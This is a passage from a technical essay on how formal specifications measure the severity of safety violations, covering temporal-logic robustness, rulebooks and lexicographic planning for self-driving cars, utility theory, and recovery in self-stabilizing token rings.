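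Vehicle-safety researchers have better measures of harm. The usual one is the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. According to *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025), NHTSA publishes curves that convert this change into the probability of injuries of different severities. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) also makes severity depend on the point of impact, such as the front or the driver's door.

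### Only the worst moment counts

Because "always" takes a minimum, the score of a run depends only on its worst moment. In *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that such a score can't distinguish one isolated glitch from repeated violations. Researchers have proposed averaging or adding up scores over time instead. The table applies some of these ideas to three invented ten-second runs, each with a margin of 1.5 metres except during the breach.

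| Breach | Minimum | Average | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m over for 1 second | −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 m over for 5 seconds | −0.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 m over for 1 second | −0.6 | 1.29 | 0.6 |

The third run is the worst by the minimum, and the first two are equal. The second run has the lowest average, but the average is positive for all three, so its sign no longer shows whether a run satisfied the specification. Total excess adds up only the amounts over the limit, so time spent within the limit can't offset violations. However, an excess of 0.1 metres for ten seconds gives the same total as 1 metre for one second, even though the harm may differ.

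Chen and colleagues add an operator that requires a condition to hold for a minimum total time within an interval. They use it to formalise an electricity standard that allows less time at higher voltages. The voltage must never exceed twice its nominal peak. In any one minute it may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds, and 1.3 times the peak for at most 16 milliseconds. The thresholds build severity into the requirement, but the overall verdict is still pass or fail.

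The new operator's robustness score also has a limitation, because it ignores how bad the worst moments of a run are. In one of the paper's examples, a condition must hold at four or more of seven time steps, and its scores at the seven steps are 1, −4, −5, 6, −6, −2 and −1. The robustness is the fourth-largest score, −2, and it would still be −2 if the −6 were −600. The score works like value-at-risk, which also ignores the size of the worst losses, but is applied to the moments of a single run.

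### What researchers have used since

The minimum and maximum rules remain the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). In work on tail risk, *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that standard optimisation techniques can minimise conditional value-at-risk, which is an upper bound on value-at-risk.

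*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) attaches a risk measure to each elementary statement in a formula instead of to the whole formula, as Safaoui and colleagues did in 2020. This makes planning easier, but the limits apply to each moment separately. If a car has an independent 5% chance of leaving its lane at each of 20 steps, it meets a 5% limit at every step but still has a 64% chance of leaving the lane at least once.

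*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating frequency from severity. Its method is for regulators who can observe a robot's behaviour but not its software. For each rule, the paper reports the share of runs that satisfy it, the worst score, and the average score of the violating runs, which is a form of conditional severity. The researchers tested a controller for a Mario Kart racing game in 100 runs before and after retraining. One rule forbids accelerating out of a sharp turn until the car has straightened up.

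| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs satisfying the rule | 87% | 95% |
| Average score of violations | −1.56 | −2.13 |
| Worst score | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Frequency × average depth | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Retraining left fewer violations, but the remaining ones were deeper on average and nearly all close to the worst. The product in the last row, which is not one of their measures, falls by almost half because violations became 2.6 times rarer and only about 1.4 times deeper. If harm is proportional to depth, the higher satisfaction rate correctly indicates that retraining reduced expected harm.

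Another of their rules requires a car that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps. The rule checks only whether the car is on the track, so there is no distance to measure. The reported averages are consistent with a score of 1 for every satisfying run and −19 for every violating run, which is again a two-valued utility. Sakano and colleagues also warn that scores for different formulas have no common scale. They call a violation severe when its score is below −10 in the racing game and below −0.5 for a small wheeled robot.

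Some recent driving research reports the severity of collisions as well as a pass-or-fail result. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) scores a car 1 if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It also records the change in speed in each at-fault collision, which distinguishes a controller that taps bumpers in car parks from one that crashes equally often but at high speed. *CCFM* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios for testing, combines the collision rate with the average relative speed at impact.

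## Traffic rules ranked by priority and scored by degree of violation

The CARLA study scored its controllers on one specification at a time. A car in traffic has to follow many rules at once, and sometimes it can't. If a broken-down van blocks a lane with a solid line beside it, the car must either cross the line or wait behind the van. Both options break a rule, so joining the rules with "and" gives both a score of 0. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that instead rules out illegal manoeuvres in advance. It disables overtaking whenever it detects a no-passing zone, which would leave the car stuck behind the van.

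Minimum-violation planning assumes that the car will have to break some rule. It looks for the plan that breaks the least important rules by as little as possible.

### Rewards for whole formulas

In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give the planner a list of LTL formulas, each with a reward. The planner looks for the trace whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. Actions have deterministic effects, so the planning problem does not involve probabilities.

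If the i-th of n formulas has a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, the total rewards rank traces lexicographically. A trace that satisfies the first formula ranks above one that violates it. If two traces both satisfy or both violate the first formula, their ranking depends on the second, and so on. With three formulas the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so satisfying the first earns more reward than satisfying the other two together.

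In the case study, three vehicles try to rescue three captured units. Each rescue earns 10 points, picking the units up in the right order earns 10, and each vehicle that gets home earns 1. The best plan rescues two units and sacrifices one vehicle, for a total of 32.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) has a driving example that shows which choices the rewards can and can't settle. A car approaches an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. In trajectory *a*, the obstacle blocks the car. In *b*, the car gets past without leaving its lane but comes closer to the obstacle than the minimum clearance. In *c* and *d*, it crosses the lane line and keeps at least the minimum clearance, and *d* is longer than *c*. The table gives a reward of 4 for getting past, and rewards of 2 and 1, in either order, for staying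 in the lane and keeping the minimum clearance.

| Trajectory | Gets past | Stays in lane | Keeps clearance | Total if lane ranks above clearance | Total if clearance ranks above lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| b | yes | yes | no | 6 | 5 |
| c | yes | no | yes | 5 | 6 |
| d | yes | no | yes | 5 | 6 |

The rewards determine which rule to break, but c and d tie even if d swings far into the oncoming lane, because each formula is still pass or fail.

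A companion paper, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013), instead presents an algorithm that guarantees the car reaches its goal while minimising a "level of unsafety" for rules such as "always travel in right lane".

### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly a trace violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. They recommend choosing the function by asking what the car should do when it has to break the rule.

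If breaking a speed limit of 45 km/h is scored only as 0 or 1, a car that has exceeded the limit can't improve its score by slowing down. They suggest multiplying the time spent over the limit by the largest excess. One second at 46 km/h then scores 1, and a minute at 90 km/h scores 2,700. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as possible.

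The rules also have priorities, but the designer doesn't have to rank every pair. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each possible relation. Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable. One trace is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

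In the obstacle example, Censi and colleagues rank getting past the obstacle first and path length last, and leave lane-keeping and clearance incomparable. Every other trajectory then beats trajectory a, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c or d. A planner needs a complete ranking, so the developers keep adding priorities until they have one. Ranking lane-keeping above clearance selects b, and the reverse order selects c.

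Suppose that b falls 5 centimetres short of the required clearance, while c puts the car half a metre into the oncoming lane for three seconds. If clearance ranks higher, c is preferred to b because of those 5 centimetres. Rulebooks also allow designers to weigh the two violations against each other by giving the rules equal rank and combining their scores in a weighted sum, but the designers then need to supply the weights.

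Strict priority can have much worse results when both rules concern serious harm. One of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding any others, so that the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. Under the same ranking, the car should avoid a light scrape that would be its fault even if this leads to a deadly collision that would be someone else's fault.

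Priorities can also provide a fairer pass-or-fail test. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues reject a recorded trajectory only if they can find another the car could have driven that violates the ranked rules less. A car that crosses a line to avoid a pedestrian passes if nothing better was possible. However, the test doesn't distinguish a car that did slightly worse than necessary from one that caused an avoidable crash, since both fail.

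### Two recent planners

The preemptive method, the standard way to plan with ranked rules, minimises violation of the top rule first, then minimises violation of the second without increasing violation of the first, and so on. Because it ignores lower-ranked rules at each step, it can commit to a poor plan early.

*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises a weighted sum of all the violations. The weights of lower-priority rules shrink as the search continues, so those rules can guide it early on, and the sum approaches strict priority in the limit. The paper compares the two methods in simulations built from recorded Waymo traffic, with five ranked rules. The table shows average violation scores.

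| Rule | Normal driving: Lexicographic Descent | Normal driving: preemptive | Cut-in: Lexicographic Descent | Cut-in: preemptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, with clearance | 0.0006 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.00006 |
| Stay on the correct carriageway | 0.00003 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Obey the speed limit | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Stay in lane | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

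In 117 of the 150 normal driving scenarios, the methods scored within 0.001 of each other on every rule. A few scenarios account for the preemptive method's violations, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

In all 15 variants of the cut-in scenario, the car's lane is jammed, another vehicle cuts in front, and the lane to the left is free. Arriving on time ranks above staying in lane, so the car should change lanes. Lexicographic Descent did so in 14 variants, and the preemptive method did so in none. Lexicographic Descent was better in 13 when the two were compared run by run, again with a tolerance of 0.001.

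In one of its two losses, the car exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 metres per second for a fifth of a second. The speed limit ranks above punctuality, so this outweighed any time saved. In the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder. The averages also favour the preemptive method under strict priority, because its average collision score is lower. A method can therefore win 13 of 15 runs and still have the worse average score on the top rule.

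Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that strict priority is too sensitive to small differences. If one trajectory has violations of 3.005 and 100 on two rules, and another has 3.006 and 2, the first ranks higher because its violation of the higher-priority rule is 0.001 smaller. They therefore divide each rule's scores into intervals and treat violations in the same interval as equal.

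The intervals also make it possible to express the whole ranking as one number. In their example of a car behind a broken-down vehicle, collision has level 0 or 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The cost of a trajectory is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

The lower two rules can add at most 27, so they never outweigh a collision.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Cost |
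|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The first two trajectories go equally far over the line, so ordinary STL robustness gives them the same score. Halder and colleagues add a term for how long the car stays over the line, so the two trajectories get different scores.

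They tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for a preemptive version. The preemptive version found no feasible plan in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, the two methods' plans were almost equally good.

In these tests, Halder and colleagues used 31 levels of violation for each of the ten lower rules, but only "satisfied" and "violated" for the top two, one of which forbids collisions. If every trajectory the planner finds ends in a collision, a gentle bump and a high-speed crash count as equal violations of the collision rule, and the planner chooses between them using rules about lanes and schedules. Halder and colleagues note that other choices are possible, and Censi and colleagues' kinetic-energy score would fit the same scheme.

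### From ranking traces to ranking risks

Halder and colleagues' planner compares single predicted trajectories. When the outcome is uncertain, a designer might average the cost over possible outcomes. In the example above, a collision adds 32 and one level of progress is worth 4, so the planner would then accept an increase of up to 12.5 percentage points in the chance of a collision to gain one level of progress. The numbers 32 and 4 are only meant to rank traces correctly, and many other numbers would do so equally well. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must also reflect how much risk the designer would accept.

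The alternative is to apply strict priority to the probabilities, so that the planner chooses the policy with the lowest probability of breaking the top rule and considers the second rule only when policies tie exactly. Suppose one route has a collision probability of 1.000 in a million and always makes the passengers an hour late, while another has a probability of 1.001 in a million and is always on time. The planner would choose the first route, even if the difference in collision probability were one in a trillion or the lower rule concerned broken legs instead of delays.

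Lower-priority rules therefore matter far less when ranking policies than when ranking traces. Many traces satisfy the top rule completely, so they tie on it and the lower rules often determine their ranking. But two policies rarely have exactly the same probability of a collision.

How the designer scores the top rule determines whether strict priority accounts for severity under that rule. Policy B from the earlier example beats policy A if the score is the probability of a violation, but A beats B if the score is the expected harm.

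### Why no utility function fits

Strict priority over probabilities satisfies three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and breaks continuity. Consider three trips:

- A is safe and on time.
- B is safe but late.
- C ends in a collision.

Strict priority ranks A above B and B above C. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any mixture with some chance of C has a higher collision probability than B, so it is worse. The only mixture left is A for certain, which is better than B, so strict priority violates continuity.

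If an expected utility set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, a gamble that gives A with probability u(B) and C otherwise would be exactly as good as B. That gamble would be the missing mixture, so no expected utility can represent strict priority over probabilities, however large the penalty for a collision.

In fact, no real-valued function can represent this ranking. Penlington and colleagues cite a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu, which we can apply to probabilities. For each collision probability x, consider two policies with that probability, one always late and one always on time. A function that represents the ranking must give the on-time policy a higher value, which leaves a gap between the two values. The gaps for different x can't overlap, because every policy with a lower collision probability has a higher value than every policy with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction,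 so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. This is impossible because the numbers between 0 and 1 can't be listed one by one, as fractions can.

Halder and colleagues avoid this problem because their rules have finitely many levels, and so do the pass-or-fail formulas of Tůmová and colleagues.

### Ignoring risk below a threshold

Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold, and scores a plan by how far its risk exceeds the threshold. Plans with a risk below the threshold tie on that rule, and the next rule decides between them. With a collision threshold of 2 in a million, the punctual route in the example above wins. The risk measure can be a conditional value-at-risk, so a collision rule scored by kinetic energy would account for the severity of rare crashes. Wongpiromsarn's later paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with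 Rulebooks* (2026), turns this into a planning algorithm and tests it on simulated highway merging, with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

The threshold limits how much a small difference can matter, but it doesn't restore continuity. A mixture of A and C is better than B if its collision probability is at most 2 in a million, and worse if it is higher. The slightest gain in comfort justifies raising the collision probability from zero to 2 in a million, but no gain in comfort justifies raising it further.

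### GUBS: a price for the goal

In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) study the same problem for planners that have to reach a goal at some cost. A common rule in that field, the dual criterion, maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. They prove that this can mean accepting an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person has to cross a river above a waterfall, and a bridge is 10,000 metres away. Swimming gets safer the further she walks first, but under the dual criterion she always walks all the way to the bridge.

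GUBS stands for "goals with utility-based semantics". The utility of a run with total cost C is

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't,

where u falls as the cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum. If K is larger than the difference between the two, every run that reaches the goal ranks above every run that doesn't, whatever they cost. Policies are ranked by expected utility, so a large enough saving can still compensate for a slightly lower chance of success. GUBS therefore combines strict priority among traces with a finite exchange rate among risks, and it satisfies continuity.

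Freire and Delgado also show how to choose K. If u ranges over 1 unit, a policy with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

P′/P > K / (1 + K).

Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The dual criterion selects the first. GUBS is guaranteed to select it too if K is above 89. With the utility function from the experiments, u(C) = e^(−0.1C), and very costly failures, GUBS selects the second policy when K is below about 80.5.

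In a simulated river 100 cells long, taking the bridge guaranteed success at a cost of 201. With K = 1, GUBS produced policies with a success probability above 0.96 for all three strengths of current. But in the strongest current, its policies had a lower success probability for the same expected cost than those from two simpler methods, one that sets a fixed penalty for giving up and one that discounts later costs.

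Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion in u, but their function is risk-seeking about costs. A certain cost of 10 has utility 0.37, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57. Some risk-seeking is unavoidable because a decreasing function with a lower bound must eventually flatten. If C includes harm to people, GUBS will therefore assign nearly the same utility to large harms and enormous ones. A designer could remove the lower bound. A successful run that does enough damage would then rank below a harmless failure, which is probably the right ranking for a delivery robot.

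### The case for priorities

All of these utilities need numerical weights, which a ranking doesn't. Halder and colleagues note that weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people easily misinterpret them, and that the scores often need converting to a common scale first. If one rule ranks above another, nobody has to decide how many metres over a lane line equal one km/h over the speed limit.

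Rankings are also easier to agree on. People who can't agree on how many dented cars are as bad as a broken leg may all accept that injuries come first. Censi and colleagues would like national regulations to set the priorities after public debate. A rulebook can leave open any priorities the debate didn't settle, but the developers then decide them.

A ranking also makes decisions easier to explain. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory does better than the chosen one on some rule, it must do worse on a rule that doesn't rank lower. After an incident, an engineer can cite that second rule to explain the choice. Adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses an existing strict preference, so a company can add local driving customs without revising the safety rules.

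The right order of rules can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts rules into groups and changes the order of the groups with the context. For example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above road-compliance rules and drive against the traffic. Progress matters more in this case because a patient's life may depend on it. That is a judgement about severity, and a ranking can express it only by switching to a different order.

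The methods that make strict priority workable also require designers to choose numbers. Halder and colleagues had to choose a range of violation scores for each rule by hand, Penlington and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001, and Wongpiromsarn's method needs a threshold for every rule. Each of these choices determines how much violation of a higher-ranked rule a planner may ignore for the sake of a lower-ranked one. This is a crude exchange rate between rules, but it is easier to set because a designer only has to decide which differences are negligible.

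## Self-stabilizing token rings and recovery within a deadline

Rulebooks measure how badly a plan breaks a rule, but not whether the system recovers afterwards. Computer scientists who design networks have worked on recovery for half a century. They call a system self-stabilizing if it always returns to correct operation without outside help, whatever state a fault leaves it in.

### Dijkstra's ring

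Dijkstra's *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974) defined self-stabilization and gave the first examples. In the distributed systems he knew, an error could leave the system in a bad state permanently, and usually did. For more than a year he had not known whether any non-trivial system could avoid this.

His simplest example is a ring of machines that take turns, for instance to use a shared device. A machine whose turn it is has a "privilege", and the ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine has a privilege. Each machine can read only its own value and its left neighbour's. With four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and values from 0 to 3, the rules are:

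- Machine 0 has a privilege if its value equals machine 3's. When it moves, it adds 1 to its value, going from 3 back to 0.
- Machines 1, 2 and 3 each have a privilege if their value differs from that of the machine numbered one lower. When they move, they copy that machine's value.

If several machines have a privilege, any one of them may move next, and the ring has to recover whatever the order.

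Suppose all four machines hold the value 1, so only machine 0 has a privilege. It changes its value to 2, machines 1, 2 and 3 copy the 2 in turn, and the privilege returns to machine 0. Now suppose a fault changes machine 2's value to 3 while the others hold 1. Machines 0, 2 and 3 then all have a privilege. If machine 2 or machine 3 moves first, the ring is legitimate again after that one move. If machine 0 moves first, recovery can take longer.

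| Move | Values of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Machine 0 | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 | 2, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Machine 2 | 2, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 1 | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 |

Dijkstra left out the proof that the ring always recovers, but the argument is short. Machine 0 can't stay still forever, because the others would eventually all copy its value, and it would then be the only machine with a privilege. The other three machines hold at most three different values, so they lack at least one of the four. Only machine 0 can introduce a missing value, and it eventually reaches one as it counts upwards. It then can't move again until machine 3 holds that value too. By then every machine has copied it, and the ring is legitimate.

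### Convergence and closure

In *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Self-Stabilizing Protocols*, Faghih, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015) write the recovery requirements in LTL. These requirements need one more operator, X, which means "in the next state".

- **Convergence:** F legitimate. From any starting state, the system eventually reaches a legitimate state.
- **Closure:** legitimate → X legitimate. From any legitimate state, the next state is legitimate too.

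Both requirements assume that no new fault occurs. Together they imply F G legitimate, "eventually legitimate for good".

Neither limits what happens during recovery. In the table above, up to three machines have a privilege at once. If the privilege gives access to a printer, three documents could be mixed together. If it gives access to a single-track railway, the result is much worse. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour during recovery can be unpredictable, and they also study two stricter requirements. In ideal stabilization, every state has to be legitimate, so the specification covers recovery as well. In monotonic stabilization, each machine may change its output at most once after a fault. If the values in the table are the outputs, the run shown there violates this requirement, because machine 3 changes its value twice.

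Convergence also has no time limit. A ring that recovers after five moves and one that recovers after five million both satisfy it.

### How long Herman's ring takes to recover

Dijkstra's ring depends on machine 0 following a different rule from the others. Herman's 1990 ring instead uses identical processes that toss coins. It has an odd number of processes, N, which all act at the same time. Each process stores a bit and has a "token" if its bit equals its neighbour's. At every step, a process with a token sets its bit by tossing a coin, while a process without one copies its neighbour's bit.

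With a fair coin, each token has an even chance of staying put or moving to the next process. Two tokens that meet cancel out. The number of tokens is always odd, so at least one always remains, and the ring is stable once only one is left.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, checked this ring with PRISM. The convergence requirement, P≥1 [ F stable ], holds from every starting state. The model for 31 processes has over two billion states, but PRISM checked the formula in under a second because the answer depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities.

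The formula is also useless for choosing the coin, because any coin that can land on either side satisfies it. With 15 processes, the worst expected recovery time is 315 steps if the coin has a 1% chance of setting the bit to 0, 30 steps if it has a 26% chance, and 33 steps if it is fair.

Expected recovery time turned out to be hard to bound. If a ring with a fair coin has three tokens, separated by distances a, b and c, the expected time to recover is 4abc/N. This is largest when the tokens are evenly spaced, with N/3 between them:

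4 × (N/3)³ / N = 4N²/27.

McIver and Morgan, who derived the formula, conjectured in 2005 that no starting state is worse, however many tokens it has. Kwiatkowska and colleagues confirmed this for every odd N up to 21. At N = 21 the worst expected time is 65.3 steps with three tokens, 63.2 with five and 61.2 with seven. With more tokens, more collisions must happen, but the tokens start closer together.

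Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) proved the conjecture for all N in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*. They assign each arrangement of tokens a score that is never negative and that falls by at least 1 per step, on average, until the ring is stable. The expected number of steps therefore can't exceed the starting score, and they show that no arrangement scores above 4N²/27. Proving this last bound was the hardest part technically. They also had to choose the score carefully, because even slight variations don't seem to work.

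The average recovery time doesn't show how often a ring misses its deadline. With three processes and three tokens, the ring stays unstable for another step only if all three tokens stay put or all three move, which has probability 1/4. The probability of recovering within k steps is therefore 1 − (1/4)ᵏ, which is 0.75 for one step and 0.98 for three. For larger rings, *Bounds on Herman's algorithm* (2014) cites a result that, among starting states with three tokens, even spacing gives the lowest probability of meeting any deadline and the longest average recovery time. For another randomised ring, in which the processes move one at a time, PRISM's case study computes the lowest probability of recovering within K steps over all starting states and all orders of moves.

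### Four requirements for recovery

The same choices arise for any system that breaks down and gets repaired. Let "fault" be true in its faulty states and "ok" in the rest, and let F≤k mean "within k steps".

| Requirement | Formula | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Return always remains possible | P≥1 [ G P>0 [ F ok ] ] | States with no way back |
| Every fault is followed by recovery | G (fault → F ok) | Faults that last forever |
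| Recovery comes within k steps | G (fault → F≤k ok) | Any fault longer than k steps |
| Timely recovery is always likely | P≥1 [ G (fault → P≥0.95 [ F≤k ok ]) ] | States where timely recovery is too unlikely |

LTL can't express the requirement that a return to the legitimate states always remains possible, because this depends on what the system could do next, and an LTL formula describes only what it does. The requirement is weak when something other than chance decides the order of moves. Faghih and colleagues note that a system that meets it can still cycle outside the legitimate states forever. But if chance alone decides what happens and the model is finite, recovery has probability 1.

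"Every fault is followed by recovery" excludes those endless circles, but it allows recovery to take longer each time. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2018) makes this objection to the standard LTL formula for answering requests, which has the same form. Suppose a machine's faults last 1 step, then 2, then 4, doubling each time, with a single working step after each. The machine satisfies the recovery property, although the share of time it works shrinks towards zero.

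Requiring recovery within a deadline rules out this machine. If nobody knows what deadline to set, Prompt-LTL, one of the logics that Neider and colleagues build on, can be used to check whether the system always meets some fixed deadline k, or to find the smallest such k. But if each repair attempt can fail by chance, a fault can outlast any k, so no deadline is always met.

The last formula nests one probability inside another. The inner part is true or false of each faulty state, depending on the probability of recovering within k steps from there. A run can therefore contain slow recoveries without violating the requirement, as long as a quick recovery was likely enough from the faulty state.

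### A machine with a 1% fault rate

Suppose a working machine has a 1% chance of developing a fault at each step, and a faulty machine has a probability r of working again at the next step. The table compares a repair rate r of 0.5, where faults last 2 steps on average, with one of 0.1, where they last 10.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no fault in 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
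| Probability that every fault is eventually followed by recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that no fault in 1,000 steps takes more than five steps to repair | 0.74 | 0.003 |
| Probability of repairing a given fault within five steps | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Average number of faulty steps in 1,000 | 20 | 90 |

The probability of never having a fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ whatever the repair rate, because the first fault violates G ok and no repair can undo the violation. The two machines therefore rank equally by this probability, although one is out of order more than four times as much as the other. Eventual recovery doesn't distinguish them either.

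The five-step deadline does distinguish the two machines, but the probability of always meeting it depends heavily on the length of the run. Over 10,000 steps, the machine with the better repair rate has only about a 5% chance of meeting the deadline every time. Over an infinite run, the probability is 0 for both machines because some repair will eventually take more than five steps.

The nested formula uses the figures 0.97 and 0.41, which come from 1 − (1 − r)⁵ and don't change with the length of the run. With a bound of 0.95, the machine with r = 0.5 passes and the one with r = 0.1 fails.

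The nested formula also helps because it still applies after a missed deadline. Under G (fault → F≤5 ok), a repair crew that has missed the deadline once has nothing left to gain, much like the robotaxi under G ¬collision. The inner part of the nested formula has to hold in every faulty state the machine might reach, including one where the fault has already lasted twenty steps, so a policy of giving up after five steps would violate the formula.

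However, the nested formula doesn't limit how often faults occur. A machine with a 50% chance of a fault at each working step would pass just as easily, so a designer would need a separate requirement to limit the fault rate.

Checking a nested formula is fast, but finding a policy that satisfies one can be very hard. Ohlmann and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete for PCTL even if policies are deterministic and depend only on the present state. If policies can randomise and use the whole history, no algorithm can solve the problem in general for a version of PCTL with time windows such as F≤5. Their algorithm accepts some nested formulas, but it doesn't allow "or" between conditions. The recovery formula needs an "or", because "fault → recovery is likely" means "ok, or recovery is likely".

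### The deadline as a new threshold

A recovery deadline is a second duty that applies once the first has been broken, like the robotaxi's duty to stay still. It is also a pass-or-fail limit on how long a fault may last. With a deadline of k steps, recovering at step k + 1 counts the same as never recovering.

Compare the repair rate of 0.1 with a slower but dependable method that always takes exactly six steps.

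| Repair method | Average length of fault | Repaired within 5 steps | Repaired within 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance at each step | 10 steps | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Always six steps | 6 steps | 0 | 1 |

The random method ranks far above the dependable one when the deadline is five steps, but below it when the deadline is six. The five-step ranking is right only if the difference between five and six steps matters, for instance because a backup battery lasts exactly five steps.

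Like limits on harm, the deadline encourages gambling. Suppose the crew can choose between the dependable method and a forced restart, which works at once 10% of the time and otherwise destroys the machine. The restart is more likely to meet a five-step deadline, because it has a 10% chance and the dependable method has none.

One remedy is to minimise expected recovery time, as in the analysis of Herman's ring. This treats every extra step as equally bad. Another is to make the deadline uncertain, like the limits on harm described earlier. If the deadline is equally likely to be any whole number of steps from 1 to 20, the dependable method meets it with probability 0.75 and the random method with probability 0.60. Either way, someone has to judge how much worse a long fault is than a short one. For continuous signals, researchers have extended STL to score how quickly a system recovers and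 how long the recovery lasts.

### Five truth values instead of two

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted to grade violations without asking the designer for any numbers. They keep the formulas of LTL but give them five truth values. For G ok, the values are:

| Truth value | When the system is ok |
|---|---|
| 1111 | Always |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many steps |
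| 0011 | At infinitely many steps, with infinitely many faulty ones |
| 0001 | At finitely many steps, but at least one |
| 0000 | Never |

Robust LTL is mainly meant to repair specifications of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system does its job", such as "if the corridor is always clear, the office robot is always on time". In ordinary LTL, this specification is true as soon as somebody blocks the corridor once, even if the robot is late every day from then on. In robust LTL, it gets the top value only if the robot's violation is no worse in degree than the corridor's, so if the corridor is blocked finitely often, the robot may be late only finitely often.

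The scale also helps when a system has to break a rule. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) describes a robot museum guide that should never enter the staff office but has to fetch a key from it to show visitors a special exhibition. A similar scale with four values ranks a plan that enters the office once above one that keeps going back, and the paper's method looks for the plan with the highest value.

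In Tabuada and Neider's logic, a plan that enters the office a million times and then never again ranks equal to a plan that enters once. Each truth value corresponds to an ordinary LTL formula, and 0111 means that F G ok is true and G ok is false. Both plans get 0111, because F G ok requires only that the faults stop at some point. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) state in *Being correct is not enough* that the logic separates only zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations. LTL could express "at most three faults", but somebody would have to choose the number, which Tabuada and Neider wanted to avoid.

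The ranking can even place a more harmful run above a less harmful one. A machine that is faulty for its first million steps and works correctly from then on gets 0111. One that has a single faulty step every million steps, forever, gets only 0011, although it works better over any period that a user is likely to care about. If a run stops, so that its last state repeats forever, the value 0011 can't occur. A run with both faulty and working steps then gets 0111 if it ends in working order and 0001 if it doesn't, whatever happened before.

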